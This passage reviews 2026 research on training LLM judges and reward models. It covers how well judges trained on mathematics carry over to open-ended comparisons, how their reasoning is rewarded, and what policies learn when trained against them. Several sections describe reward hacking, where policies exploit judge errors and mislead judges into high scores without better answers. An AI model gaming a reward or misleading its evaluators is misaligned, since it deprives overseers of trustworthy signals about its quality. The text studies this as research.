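A better test of open-ended judgement would use pairs in which both answers address the request and people agree on which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test close to this, built from proposals for AI safety research. The models tested were general-purpose ones rather than specialised judges, so the results are only indirect evidence of what judge training can do, but they show how far general ability carries over to one difficult kind of open-ended comparison.

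Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find out why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers were assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

In the first round of scoring, two researchers comparing the same two proposals for a question agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, excluding ties. If the researchers were interchangeable, then by the formula above even a perfect judge would match a researcher's choice only about 62% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only comparisons in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. After they also limited each proposal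 to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained.

They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these labels. To get this figure, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label, and checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people, which adds noise. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

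The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others scored between about 41% and the high 50s, and none was clearly better than chance. People reached 77% on the same pairs, so human disagreement can't explain this shortfall as it might on PPE Preference.

Even the 60% score is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models each guessed at random once on each of 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60%. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's results over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt, which probably removes some of that luck. Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, so it may not be entirely chance. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general AI agent benchmarks.

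Some of the errors have familiar causes, such as sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the order changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to be less accurate.

Another cause bears directly on J1's data. The models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, because they gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. The researchers and the models had the same scoring guide, which included an instruction not to focus on this. The question still drove 42% of the models' written justifications for such pairs, compared with 5% for proposals that answered different questions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same setup, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the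 question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

Altered-instruction pairs reward a judge for giving more weight to how closely an answer fits the request. This helps when one answer misses the point, as in half of Chat-Hard. The same weighting could make a judge worse when both answers are relevant and one contains a better idea. Testing J1 and untrained Qwen3-32B on a larger set of proposals for the same questions would show whether it does.

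## What the judge learns to do in its reasoning

J1's reward depends only on its verdict, so its training doesn't prescribe any way of reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues nevertheless saw it learn to list criteria for a good answer, write its own reference answer, recheck claims, and compare the two answers it is judging. The pairwise versions settle at about 500 tokens of reasoning. The pointwise version, which has nothing to compare, writes 300 to 400.

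Whitehouse and colleagues credit these habits for J1's better verdicts. But they didn't test the judge with one habit removed at a time, so evidence that a particular habit helps has to come from other work.

### Which habits suit open-ended answers

Writing a reference answer is the behavior most closely tied to mathematics, where the judge can compare final results. For an open-ended question, such as how to ask for a raise, the judge's draft is only one of many good answers. The draft may help the judge notice what another answer leaves out, but it may also lead the judge to mark down a good approach that is missing from the draft.

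Rechecking helps the judge whenever an answer makes claims, including in open-ended tasks. Advice about a raise, for example, can misstate employment law, just as a proof can misstate a theorem. Rechecking doesn't help the judge choose between two accurate answers when one is kinder or better written.

A judge can state criteria and compare answers for any prompt, but the skill lies in choosing the right criteria. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes choosing criteria from "application rigor", which is how carefully the judge applies them. In mathematics the criterion is nearly always correctness, so mathematics pairs train the judge to apply a criterion carefully but give it little practice at choosing one.

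### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A correct verdict earns the full reward even when the reasons for it are wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both accurate and picks the better organised one. The human critique picks the same answer, but does so because the other contains historical errors.

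Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of possible verdicts. Faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number in mathematics, but a guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a judge with accuracy $a$ either finds the deciding difference or guesses. Its wrong verdicts are then all guesses, and it guesses right equally often, so lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/a$ of its correct verdicts, or 25% at an accuracy of 80% and 43% at 70%.

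On HelpSteer3, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. On mathematics problems, correct verdicts with flawed critiques were extremely rare. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so some of these critiques may give valid reasons that the annotator left out. Still, Gemini's matching of main points agreed with hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques.

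Reinforcement learning favours checking over guessing, but it also favours relying on superficial cues that predict the label. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a judge learns when training rewards only its verdict. They had GPT-5 split the human-written explanations in HelpSteer3 into points, and another model matched these one-to-one with the judge's reasons. "Rationale consistency" is the share of human points that the judge also makes.

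In one example, a user asks for adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The adverts should tell people to play in advance to relieve stress. The human annotators preferred answer B because answer A omits the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, though they faulted B for leaving out "in advance". OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 identified three of these four points, while o3-mini identified none and instead praised B's emojis and its heading, which labels the adverts as under 100 characters.

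Rewarding a Qwen3 judge only for its verdicts made its reasons less like people's. Its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on 207 creative-writing pairs. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. J1 was trained on different pairs, but this result shows that a verdict reward doesn't reliably encourage judges to compare answers, as Whitehouse and colleagues saw J1 do.

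### Rewarding reasons that match people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}(k).$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $|R_h|$ is the number of human points. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives a correct verdict with three reasons. If the first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29, so the reward is higher when matching reasons come earlier.

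Under this formula, a correct verdict supported by valid reasons that no annotator mentioned earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

Compared with verdict-only training on the same data, the combined reward raised JudgeBench accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The judges were trained on human preferences from HelpSteer3 and tested against JudgeBench's answer keys, so learning people's reasons helped them recognise correct answers. However, HelpSteer3 includes science and code, so this isn't transfer from purely open-ended prompts.

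The reasons themselves transferred poorly. Rationale consistency rose to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, 12 points above the untrained model, but only to 25.3% on creative writing, a gain of 1.4 points. The 12-point gain may be inflated. Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of the 1,553 HelpSteer3 validation examples left after removing ties and duplicates also appear word for word in its training set. If Wang, Liu and colleagues' test set includes such examples, their judge may have seen some of the reasons during training.

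Human explanations are also scarce. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for only 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs. From these, a second model learns to list the points a good critique should cover, and then writes such lists for the other pairs. A critique's score falls when it omits a point, and falls further when it gets one wrong. If every output in a group reaches the wrong verdict, the judge receives feedback on what one critique missed, but not the label, and tries again. A successful revision gives GRPO the contrast it needs to learn from that group. Li, Wang and colleagues report gains on all seven test sets, including two for writing, although the training data include pairs from the training split of one of these.

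Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using human explanations as the standard, because a valid critique can differ from the human one, and a critique that resembles it can rest on false claims. Their method, DeCert, scores a critique on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences, and whether it supports the verdict. It combines the scores as a geometric mean, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another. When all eight sampled evaluations of a pair reach the right verdict, DPO trains the judge to prefer the best-reasoned one to the worst. Language models assign the scores, so DeCert depends on how well they recognise which differences are important.

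### Learning from written feedback

Hong and colleagues train on the same kind of human explanation without turning it into a reward. In self-distillation, one model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the prompt and both answers, and writes an evaluation. As the teacher, it also sees the annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation, and predicts each next token of the student's evaluation. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's by reducing

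$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is everything the student has seen and written before token $t$, and $z$ is the explanation. Unlike GRPO's advantage, this loss differs from token to token. It is largest where the explanation would have changed what the judge wrote. Passages that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens in a sample of evaluations and 44.4% of the loss, so the method concentrates on criterion choice.

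The explanation can make the teacher more certain or less certain than the student. For one answer explaining some TypeScript code, the annotator's phrase "correctly includes" made the teacher 97% confident that the next criterion should be "Correctness". For a story, the student was 83% confident in "Originality", but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspect that the confident cases teach the judge to memorise particular words. They therefore rank the tokens by

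$$\Delta H_t = H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big) - H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\big),$$

the amount by which the explanation reduces uncertainty, and ignore the 70% with the highest values.

Masking those tokens raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's average over RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 from 80.2% to 82.5%. Masking a random 70% gave 79.6%, and masking the 70% with the lowest values gave 79.2%, so the choice of tokens seems to matter. But masking the top 30% or 50% gave less than 81%, so the benefit doesn't grow smoothly with the share of tokens masked, and some of it could be chance.

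The table compares verdict-only training with three methods that also train the reasons, on two sections of RM-Bench.

| Method | Starting model | Chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' combined reward | Qwen3, 14B | 72.3 → 75.7 | 92.6 → 95.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues' combined reward | Qwen3, 30B | 68.7 → 74.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 |
| Self-distillation with masking | Qwen3, 4B | 68.9 → 78.0 | 94.0 → 94.1 |
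| Self-distillation with masking | Qwen3, 30B | 74.1 → 80.5 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
| DeCert | Llama-3.1, 8B | 64.6 → 69.6 | 59.0 → 60.9 |
| DeCert | Qwen3, 8B | 73.1 → 77.8 | 69.8 → 70.9 |

All six judges gained more on chat than on mathematics. Most had little room to improve on mathematics, but DeCert's judges had plenty and still gained less there. This fits the idea that rewarding judges for their verdicts teaches them rigour fairly well but does a poor job of teaching them which criteria to use.

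The chat, factuality and focus sections of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 mainly test accuracy and relevance, although Hong and colleagues call them "subjective". The 30-billion-parameter self-distilled judge beat the verdict-trained one by 7.4 points on factuality and 5.7 on focus, but trailed it by 3.3 on mathematics and 4.0 on safety. These results show that the self-distilled judge got better at recognising when accuracy or relevance should decide the verdict, but they provide little evidence about its taste.

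Hong and colleagues' creative-writing test is more relevant to taste. For each prompt, a model wrote eight responses, and a judge picked one through a knockout tournament. The self-distilled judge's picks beat a fixed reference response 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the verdict-trained judge's picks. Without masking, the self-distilled judge's rate was 61.2%, so most of the gain came from the written feedback. Claude Sonnet 5 decided these final comparisons, and human readers might have decided them differently.

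### Breadth and depth

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judging correctness and judging preference require different ways of reasoning. In its "breadth" style, the judge considers many criteria, merged from several independent evaluations. In its "depth" style, the judge first solves the task itself, much as J1 does when it writes a reference answer, and then applies up to three criteria with that solution in mind.

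Versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model each learned a reasoning style from 9,000 examples, then trained with GRPO on another 21,000 pairs, with a reward that depended only on the verdict. The mixed version learned to use breadth on preference tasks and depth on correctness tasks, while the ordinary version learned unstructured reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over parts of five test sets.

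| Reasoning style | Preference, before GRPO | Preference, after | Correctness, before GRPO | Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

Before GRPO, the depth and breadth styles each helped on one kind of task and hurt on the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example of each failure. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and people prefer the answer in Japanese to a more detailed one in English. The depth judge works out its own answer, then rewards detail and misses the language mismatch. In the second, the breadth judge prefers a wrong answer to a chemistry question because that answer discusses every option.

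GRPO also taught the mixed judge when to use each style. The share of evaluations in which its style suited the task rose from 73% to 95%, even though the reward depended only on the verdict. So a verdict reward can improve the choice of style when the judge can already use both styles and the training pairs include both kinds of task. If a judge were trained only on mathematics, the reward would not favor keeping the breadth style.

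The preference scores are still little evidence about taste. The styles score almost the same on PPE's part of the preference tasks, which is presumably its human votes. Based on the published scores and averages, all four judges score between about 60.7% and 61.6% there after GRPO. The larger differences come from test sets such as RewardBench and RM-Bench, where many labels depend on relevance or accuracy.

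### Writing the criteria first

A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a judge is less accurate with a careless rubric than with none. When GPT-4o wrote criteria from the prompt alone and then judged by them, its accuracy fell from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench and from 67.1% to 55.2% on PPE Preference, so listing criteria does not in itself improve judging.

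Recursive Rubric Decomposition starts from criteria that a model writes after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of these answers satisfy a criterion, the model treats it as too broad and splits it into narrower ones. A filter drops duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, usually with about 20 criteria. Using the resulting rubrics, GPT-4o scored 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on PPE Preference without further training.

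The final step gives less weight to criteria that overlap. Suppose $m$ criteria are equally informative, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. With equal weights, they are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 criteria are worth 1.9, so a long list can contain little information.

Much of the JudgeBench gain depends on a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the sample answers and could often supply the correct solution. When GPT-4o wrote all the samples, accuracy was 62.3%.

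The PPE Preference score matters more for transfer. It is 5 points above the best result in Frick and colleagues' tests, so a judge can predict people's votes better than those results suggested. Human disagreement therefore can't explain why the 70-billion-parameter J1 stayed at about 66%. The filter may have raised the score by favouring the strong model's style, which voters may also like, but J1 evidently missed something that GPT-4o could use when given suitable criteria.

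### Preferences that criteria don't capture

Even good rubrics may leave out part of what people like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions. It compares three predictors on each of 42 tasks. The "verifiable" predictor uses only programs, such as a check that code passes its tests. The "articulable" one adds criteria that a language model can apply from a written description. The full model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the texts and people's choices.

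They score each predictor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a favoured text above an unfavoured one, where 0.5 is chance. The articulable share of preference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{articulable}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For Reddit votes on short stories, the two AUCs are 0.665 and 0.792, which gives a share of 57%. The share is at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. It tends to be higher for experts' selections than for popular votes.

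The full model could be using irrelevant cues, such as when someone posted a text, or the researchers could have missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues removed many such cues, estimated the value of undiscovered criteria, and tried better judges and prompts. The gap remained, but they don't call it tacit knowledge. It shows only that a model trained on people's choices learned something that another model couldn't recover from written criteria.

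Even in mathematics, correctness can be a weak predictor of which answer people prefer. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that check for correctness barely predicted which answer the asker accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief, clear and without gaps, reached about 0.65. Most of the answers may have been correct, or the programs may have been poor at checking informal proofs. Either way, a judge that learned only to find errors would have missed much of what askers valued.

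A judge rewarded for giving the reasons that annotators wrote down could also lose some of their unstated preferences. Spangher and colleagues had the full and articulable models rank the same machine-written answers. The articulable model ranked the full model's favourite at about the 70th percentile, while the full model ranked the articulable model's favourite at only about the 60th. This suggests that choosing by stated criteria loses some unstated preference, though no people judged these answers.

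### The cases for and against transfer

The argument for transfer is that many open-ended comparisons depend on something a careful reader can check. The Tips adverts broke a character limit, and the answer about Afghanistan was in the wrong language. A judge that learned to verify claims on mathematics could catch both errors if it checked for them. The best experimental evidence is that, under GRPO, the depth judge gained 5.1 points on preference tasks and caught up with the breadth judge, which gained only 1.3 on correctness. Solving and checking therefore adapted to preference tasks much better than listing criteria adapted to correctness. But the GRPO pairs included preference tasks, so this shows that solving and checking can adapt with practice on those tasks, not that it would adapt after training on mathematics alone.

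The case against transfer is that mathematics pairs give a judge almost no practice at deciding what matters, and no information about preferences that people can't put into words. The strongest evidence is that rationale consistency on creative writing fell after verdict-only training. That judge had trained on human preferences, including for general conversation, yet its reasons for judging stories became less like people's. Mathematics pairs contain even less information about such reasons. J4R's drop on chat after training on answer-key pairs also supports this case, though it may be chance. A language model may already have some taste from the text it learned to predict, but rewarding it for finding the right solution doesn't encourage it to use that taste, and J4R's prompt includes an instruction to ignore style, which discourages it.

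## When the judge trains another model

Researchers usually test a judge on answers collected in advance, but a policy keeps writing new ones during training and learns to write more of any kind the judge overrates. A mistake too rare to affect the judge's measured accuracy can therefore shape what the policy learns.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and gives most of a policy's answers a 6. It also gives a 9 to one useless kind of answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. A test set of 738 answers would probably contain one of these at most. Now let the policy train on the judge's scores, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the original policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective is

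$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the judge's score. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the three extra points multiply the odds of the useless answer by $e^6$, or about 400, and it makes up 29% of what the policy writes. If $\beta$ is 0.25, it makes up 99%. When a policy raises its score by exploiting a judge's mistakes, researchers call it reward hacking.

Accuracy on a fixed test can also mislead in simpler ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar expressions, and tried three checkers as the source of rewards. One of them, general-verifier, is a small model trained to compare final answers. It agreed with human labels on 83% of 168 difficult comparisons, but the model trained on its rewards fell from an average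 of 13.3% to 9.5% over several benchmarks. With gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the checker, the average rose to 31.8%.

The policy even did better with math-verify, a rule-based program, reaching 16.3%, although math-verify was wrong on about 94% of the same 168 comparisons. Aggarwal and colleagues had picked those comparisons from cases where math-verify disagreed with OpenAI's o3, so its usual error rate is much lower. A judge's accuracy depends on which answers it grades, and the mix of answers a policy writes during training differs from the test's and keeps changing.

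### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the same judges on fixed answers and as sources of reward. They used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge, in place of human opinion. Smaller judges learned to predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that it gave a large set of answers. Policies then trained on the smaller judges' scores, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers. Because gpt-oss-120b sets the standard throughout, any disagreement with it counts as the smaller judge's error, but the results don't show whether people would like the answers.

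The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 examples from a general collection of user requests. Some judges output only a score, which they learned by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO. If the reference score is $s$ and the judge predicts $\hat{s}$, the reward is

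$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the output contains no valid score. This is a lenient rule, since a prediction that is two points off still earns 0.95.

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement on 738 held-out examples. The scale is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Reasoning helped most of the untrained Qwen3 models considerably. After training, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges was much smaller.

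They then used the judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. When the training judge was a non-reasoning model, its scores climbed, reaching the maximum of 9 in most runs, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell steeply. Larger training judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

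For policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still deteriorated, but less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

| Judge | How it learned | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies, as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
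|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | Fine-tuning on scores | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | Fine-tuning on scores | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitation, then GRPO | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Imitation, then GRPO | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

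Agreement on fixed answers doesn't predict the outcomes in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement had rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, but the policies trained against it still hacked the reward. The 4-billion-parameter judge whose training began with imitation agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost exactly as often as the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone, but the policies trained against the two judges turned out very differently.

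Liu and colleagues found, however, that the best-scoring policies had won by misleading their judges, including GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, so rising scores did not mean better answers. The reasoning judges had probably copied gpt-oss-120b closely enough to share its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit the small judge also misled the large one. The non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, which gpt-oss-120b could detect. The experiment shows which judges reproduce gpt-oss-120b's standards when a policy is trained against them, but it gives no reason to expect a better model for users.

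### How much reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning did little for the reasoning judges that began with imitation. After the imitation stage, 5 to 10% of their outputs were badly formed, with problems such as repetition or failing to stop. GRPO cut this to less than 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of its benefit to this fix. Most of what made these judges different evidently came from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

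That is discouraging for training judges on verdicts alone, as J1 does. But gpt-oss-120b was both the teacher and the final evaluator, which gave imitation an unusual advantage. A judge trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning should match its later scores better than one trained only on its verdicts. Developers who want to satisfy people have no comparable record of human reasoning, apart from short written explanations like those in HelpSteer3.

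The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. These versions wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens and reached agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies hacked the low-effort judge most severely. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were worse than those trained with the high-effort judge. Long reasoning wasn't sufficient, however. When an untrained Qwen3-4B served as the reasoning judge, its scores for the policies rose quickly, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

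These judges were all trained on a wide range of requests, so they can't be used to test whether skill learned on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended judging. A judge trained only on mathematics would be a better test.

### A judge trained on mathematics as the reward

Aggarwal and colleagues, who include several of J1's developers, built such a judge from Qwen3-32B with J1's training recipe. The judge marks one answer at a time as correct or incorrect. Its 18,774 training examples came from two collections of mathematical and scientific problems. Qwen3-1.7B, the model they planned to train as the policy, generated 16 answers to each problem, and gpt-oss-120b labelled them.

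They call these problems "hard to verify" because a program can't reliably tell whether two complicated expressions are equivalent. The problems still have right answers, unlike requests for advice or fiction. "Easy-to-verify" problems have answers that a program such as math-verify can check.

The researchers trained the policy on 3,000 problems of one kind or the other. They compared the judge with math-verify and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. They also trained a second version of the judge that receives the correct answer. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

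| Source of reward | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| math-verify, with answer key | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| J1-type judge, no answer key | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| J1-type judge, with answer key | 40.9 | 43.2 |

The judge did slightly better than math-verify on easy-to-verify problems and led by more than seven points on hard-to-verify ones, where math-verify wrongly rejects many correct answers. This is good evidence that judges can extend reinforcement learning to mathematics that programs can't check.

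Training the judge contributed less. Qwen3-32B without J1 training, instructed to mark the answers, raised the policy to 41.9% on the hard-to-verify problems, so the J1 recipe added only 1.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one competition, HMMT 2024, where the policy scored 33.3% with the trained judge and 26.7% with the untrained one, a difference of two problems in 30. On the other four competitions, the trained judge's lead averages less than 0.3 points.

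A more accurate judge also did not produce a better policy. The published differences imply that the judge with the answer key was right on 92% of validation answers and the one without it on about 82%, yet the two policies finished within 0.2 points of each other. Perhaps the less accurate judge's mistakes were scattered enough to average out during training, or perhaps a 1.7-billion-parameter model could improve little more with more accurate rewards.

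Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a small test of transfer within mathematics. They trained two more judges from Qwen3-32B, using answers written by Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B rather than by the policy. Both judges got better at judging answers like those in their own training data, but policies trained with their rewards scored 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% reached with the untrained judge. The judge trained on the policy's own answers led to a score of 43.4%. HMMT 2024 again accounts for more than half of each gap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if learning to judge one model's solutions doesn't help much with judging another's, transfer from mathematics to essays seems harder.

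The policy also improved on physics problems, from 15.6% to 18.8%, although it was trained only on math problems. The judge may have been trained on some physics problems, because one of its two sources of problems, the Principia Collection, covers physics.

The same work includes open-ended tasks, but this part does not test transfer. The policy, again Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 1,000 WildChat prompts and improved on all three measures in the table. These results are for the policy when it reasons before answering.

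| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard 2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B, another reward model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

The judge here was an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B that compared the policy's answers in pairs. One figure caption names the J1-trained judge, but the results table and text name the untrained one, and Aggarwal and colleagues leave judge training for open-ended tasks to future work. So these results show that a small model can usefully judge its own conversational answers, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as the final graders, but not whether training it to judge mathematics answers would have made it a better judge. Rewarding the same WildChat policy with the mathematics-trained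 judge, and then with untrained Qwen3-32B, would test that directly.

### Transfer within the policy

A policy can also transfer skill from one kind of task to another while the source of reward stays fixed. *Where and What to Reward?* studies this by varying the prompts and the type of reward separately. Each run used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or chat. The reward came either from a check against the correct answer or from Skywork-Reward-V2.

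| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Academic subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

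The choice of prompts and reward hardly affected mathematics or code but strongly affected conversation, where the best results required both chat prompts and a reward model. Training on mathematics improved conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%, but chat training improved it more than twice as much. The chat-trained policy led the mathematics-trained one by 31 points when Qwen2-72B graded the conversations, but by only 13 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them.

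The runs in the table trained the policy to write good answers, while the judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, stayed fixed. They therefore don't show whether training would make a judge better at recognising good answers. The base model probably already had much of the necessary mathematical ability, and reinforcement learning brought it out. Consistent with this, about 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of the gain in mathematics, while conversation kept improving up to 5,000. A judge trained on mathematics would instead need to gain better standards for comparing other models' essays or advice.

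The starting model also affects how useful a reward appears. The same Skywork reward model added less than a point in Aggarwal and colleagues' runs on hard-to-verify mathematics, where the policy had already been through extensive post-training. A base model is easier to improve, so large gains from one are weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

### What training against a judge can damage

Even if a judge ranks answers well, its preferences may not suit every task. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, from the company Gnani.AI, describes an example in unusual detail, from an unreleased version of its model for English and eight Indian languages. The developers trained a judge mostly on preference pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, labelled by Google's Gemini Flash. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, while one nine times its size scored 87.3%, but the developers had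 not checked it against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

Training the policy on this judge's comparisons raised its score by 13.2 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench, 8.8 on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 on mathematics. The same training lowered its F1 scores by 24 to 38 points on extractive question-answering tests, which require copying a short answer out of a passage. The policy usually still found the answer but put it in a full sentence. F1 measures word overlap with the expected answer, so a five-word sentence containing the right one-word answer scores only 33%. A person chatting with the model might prefer the sentence, but it wouldn't suit a program that expects a single name.

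The policy also became clearly worse at translating into English. When asked for a translation, it wrote in the Latin alphabet only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead, even though its reward also included a term for consistent script.

The policy's reasoning could also degrade, because the judge saw only the final answer. When the developers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. A target range for length shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the policy's AIME score by more than 25 points. The developers eventually penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

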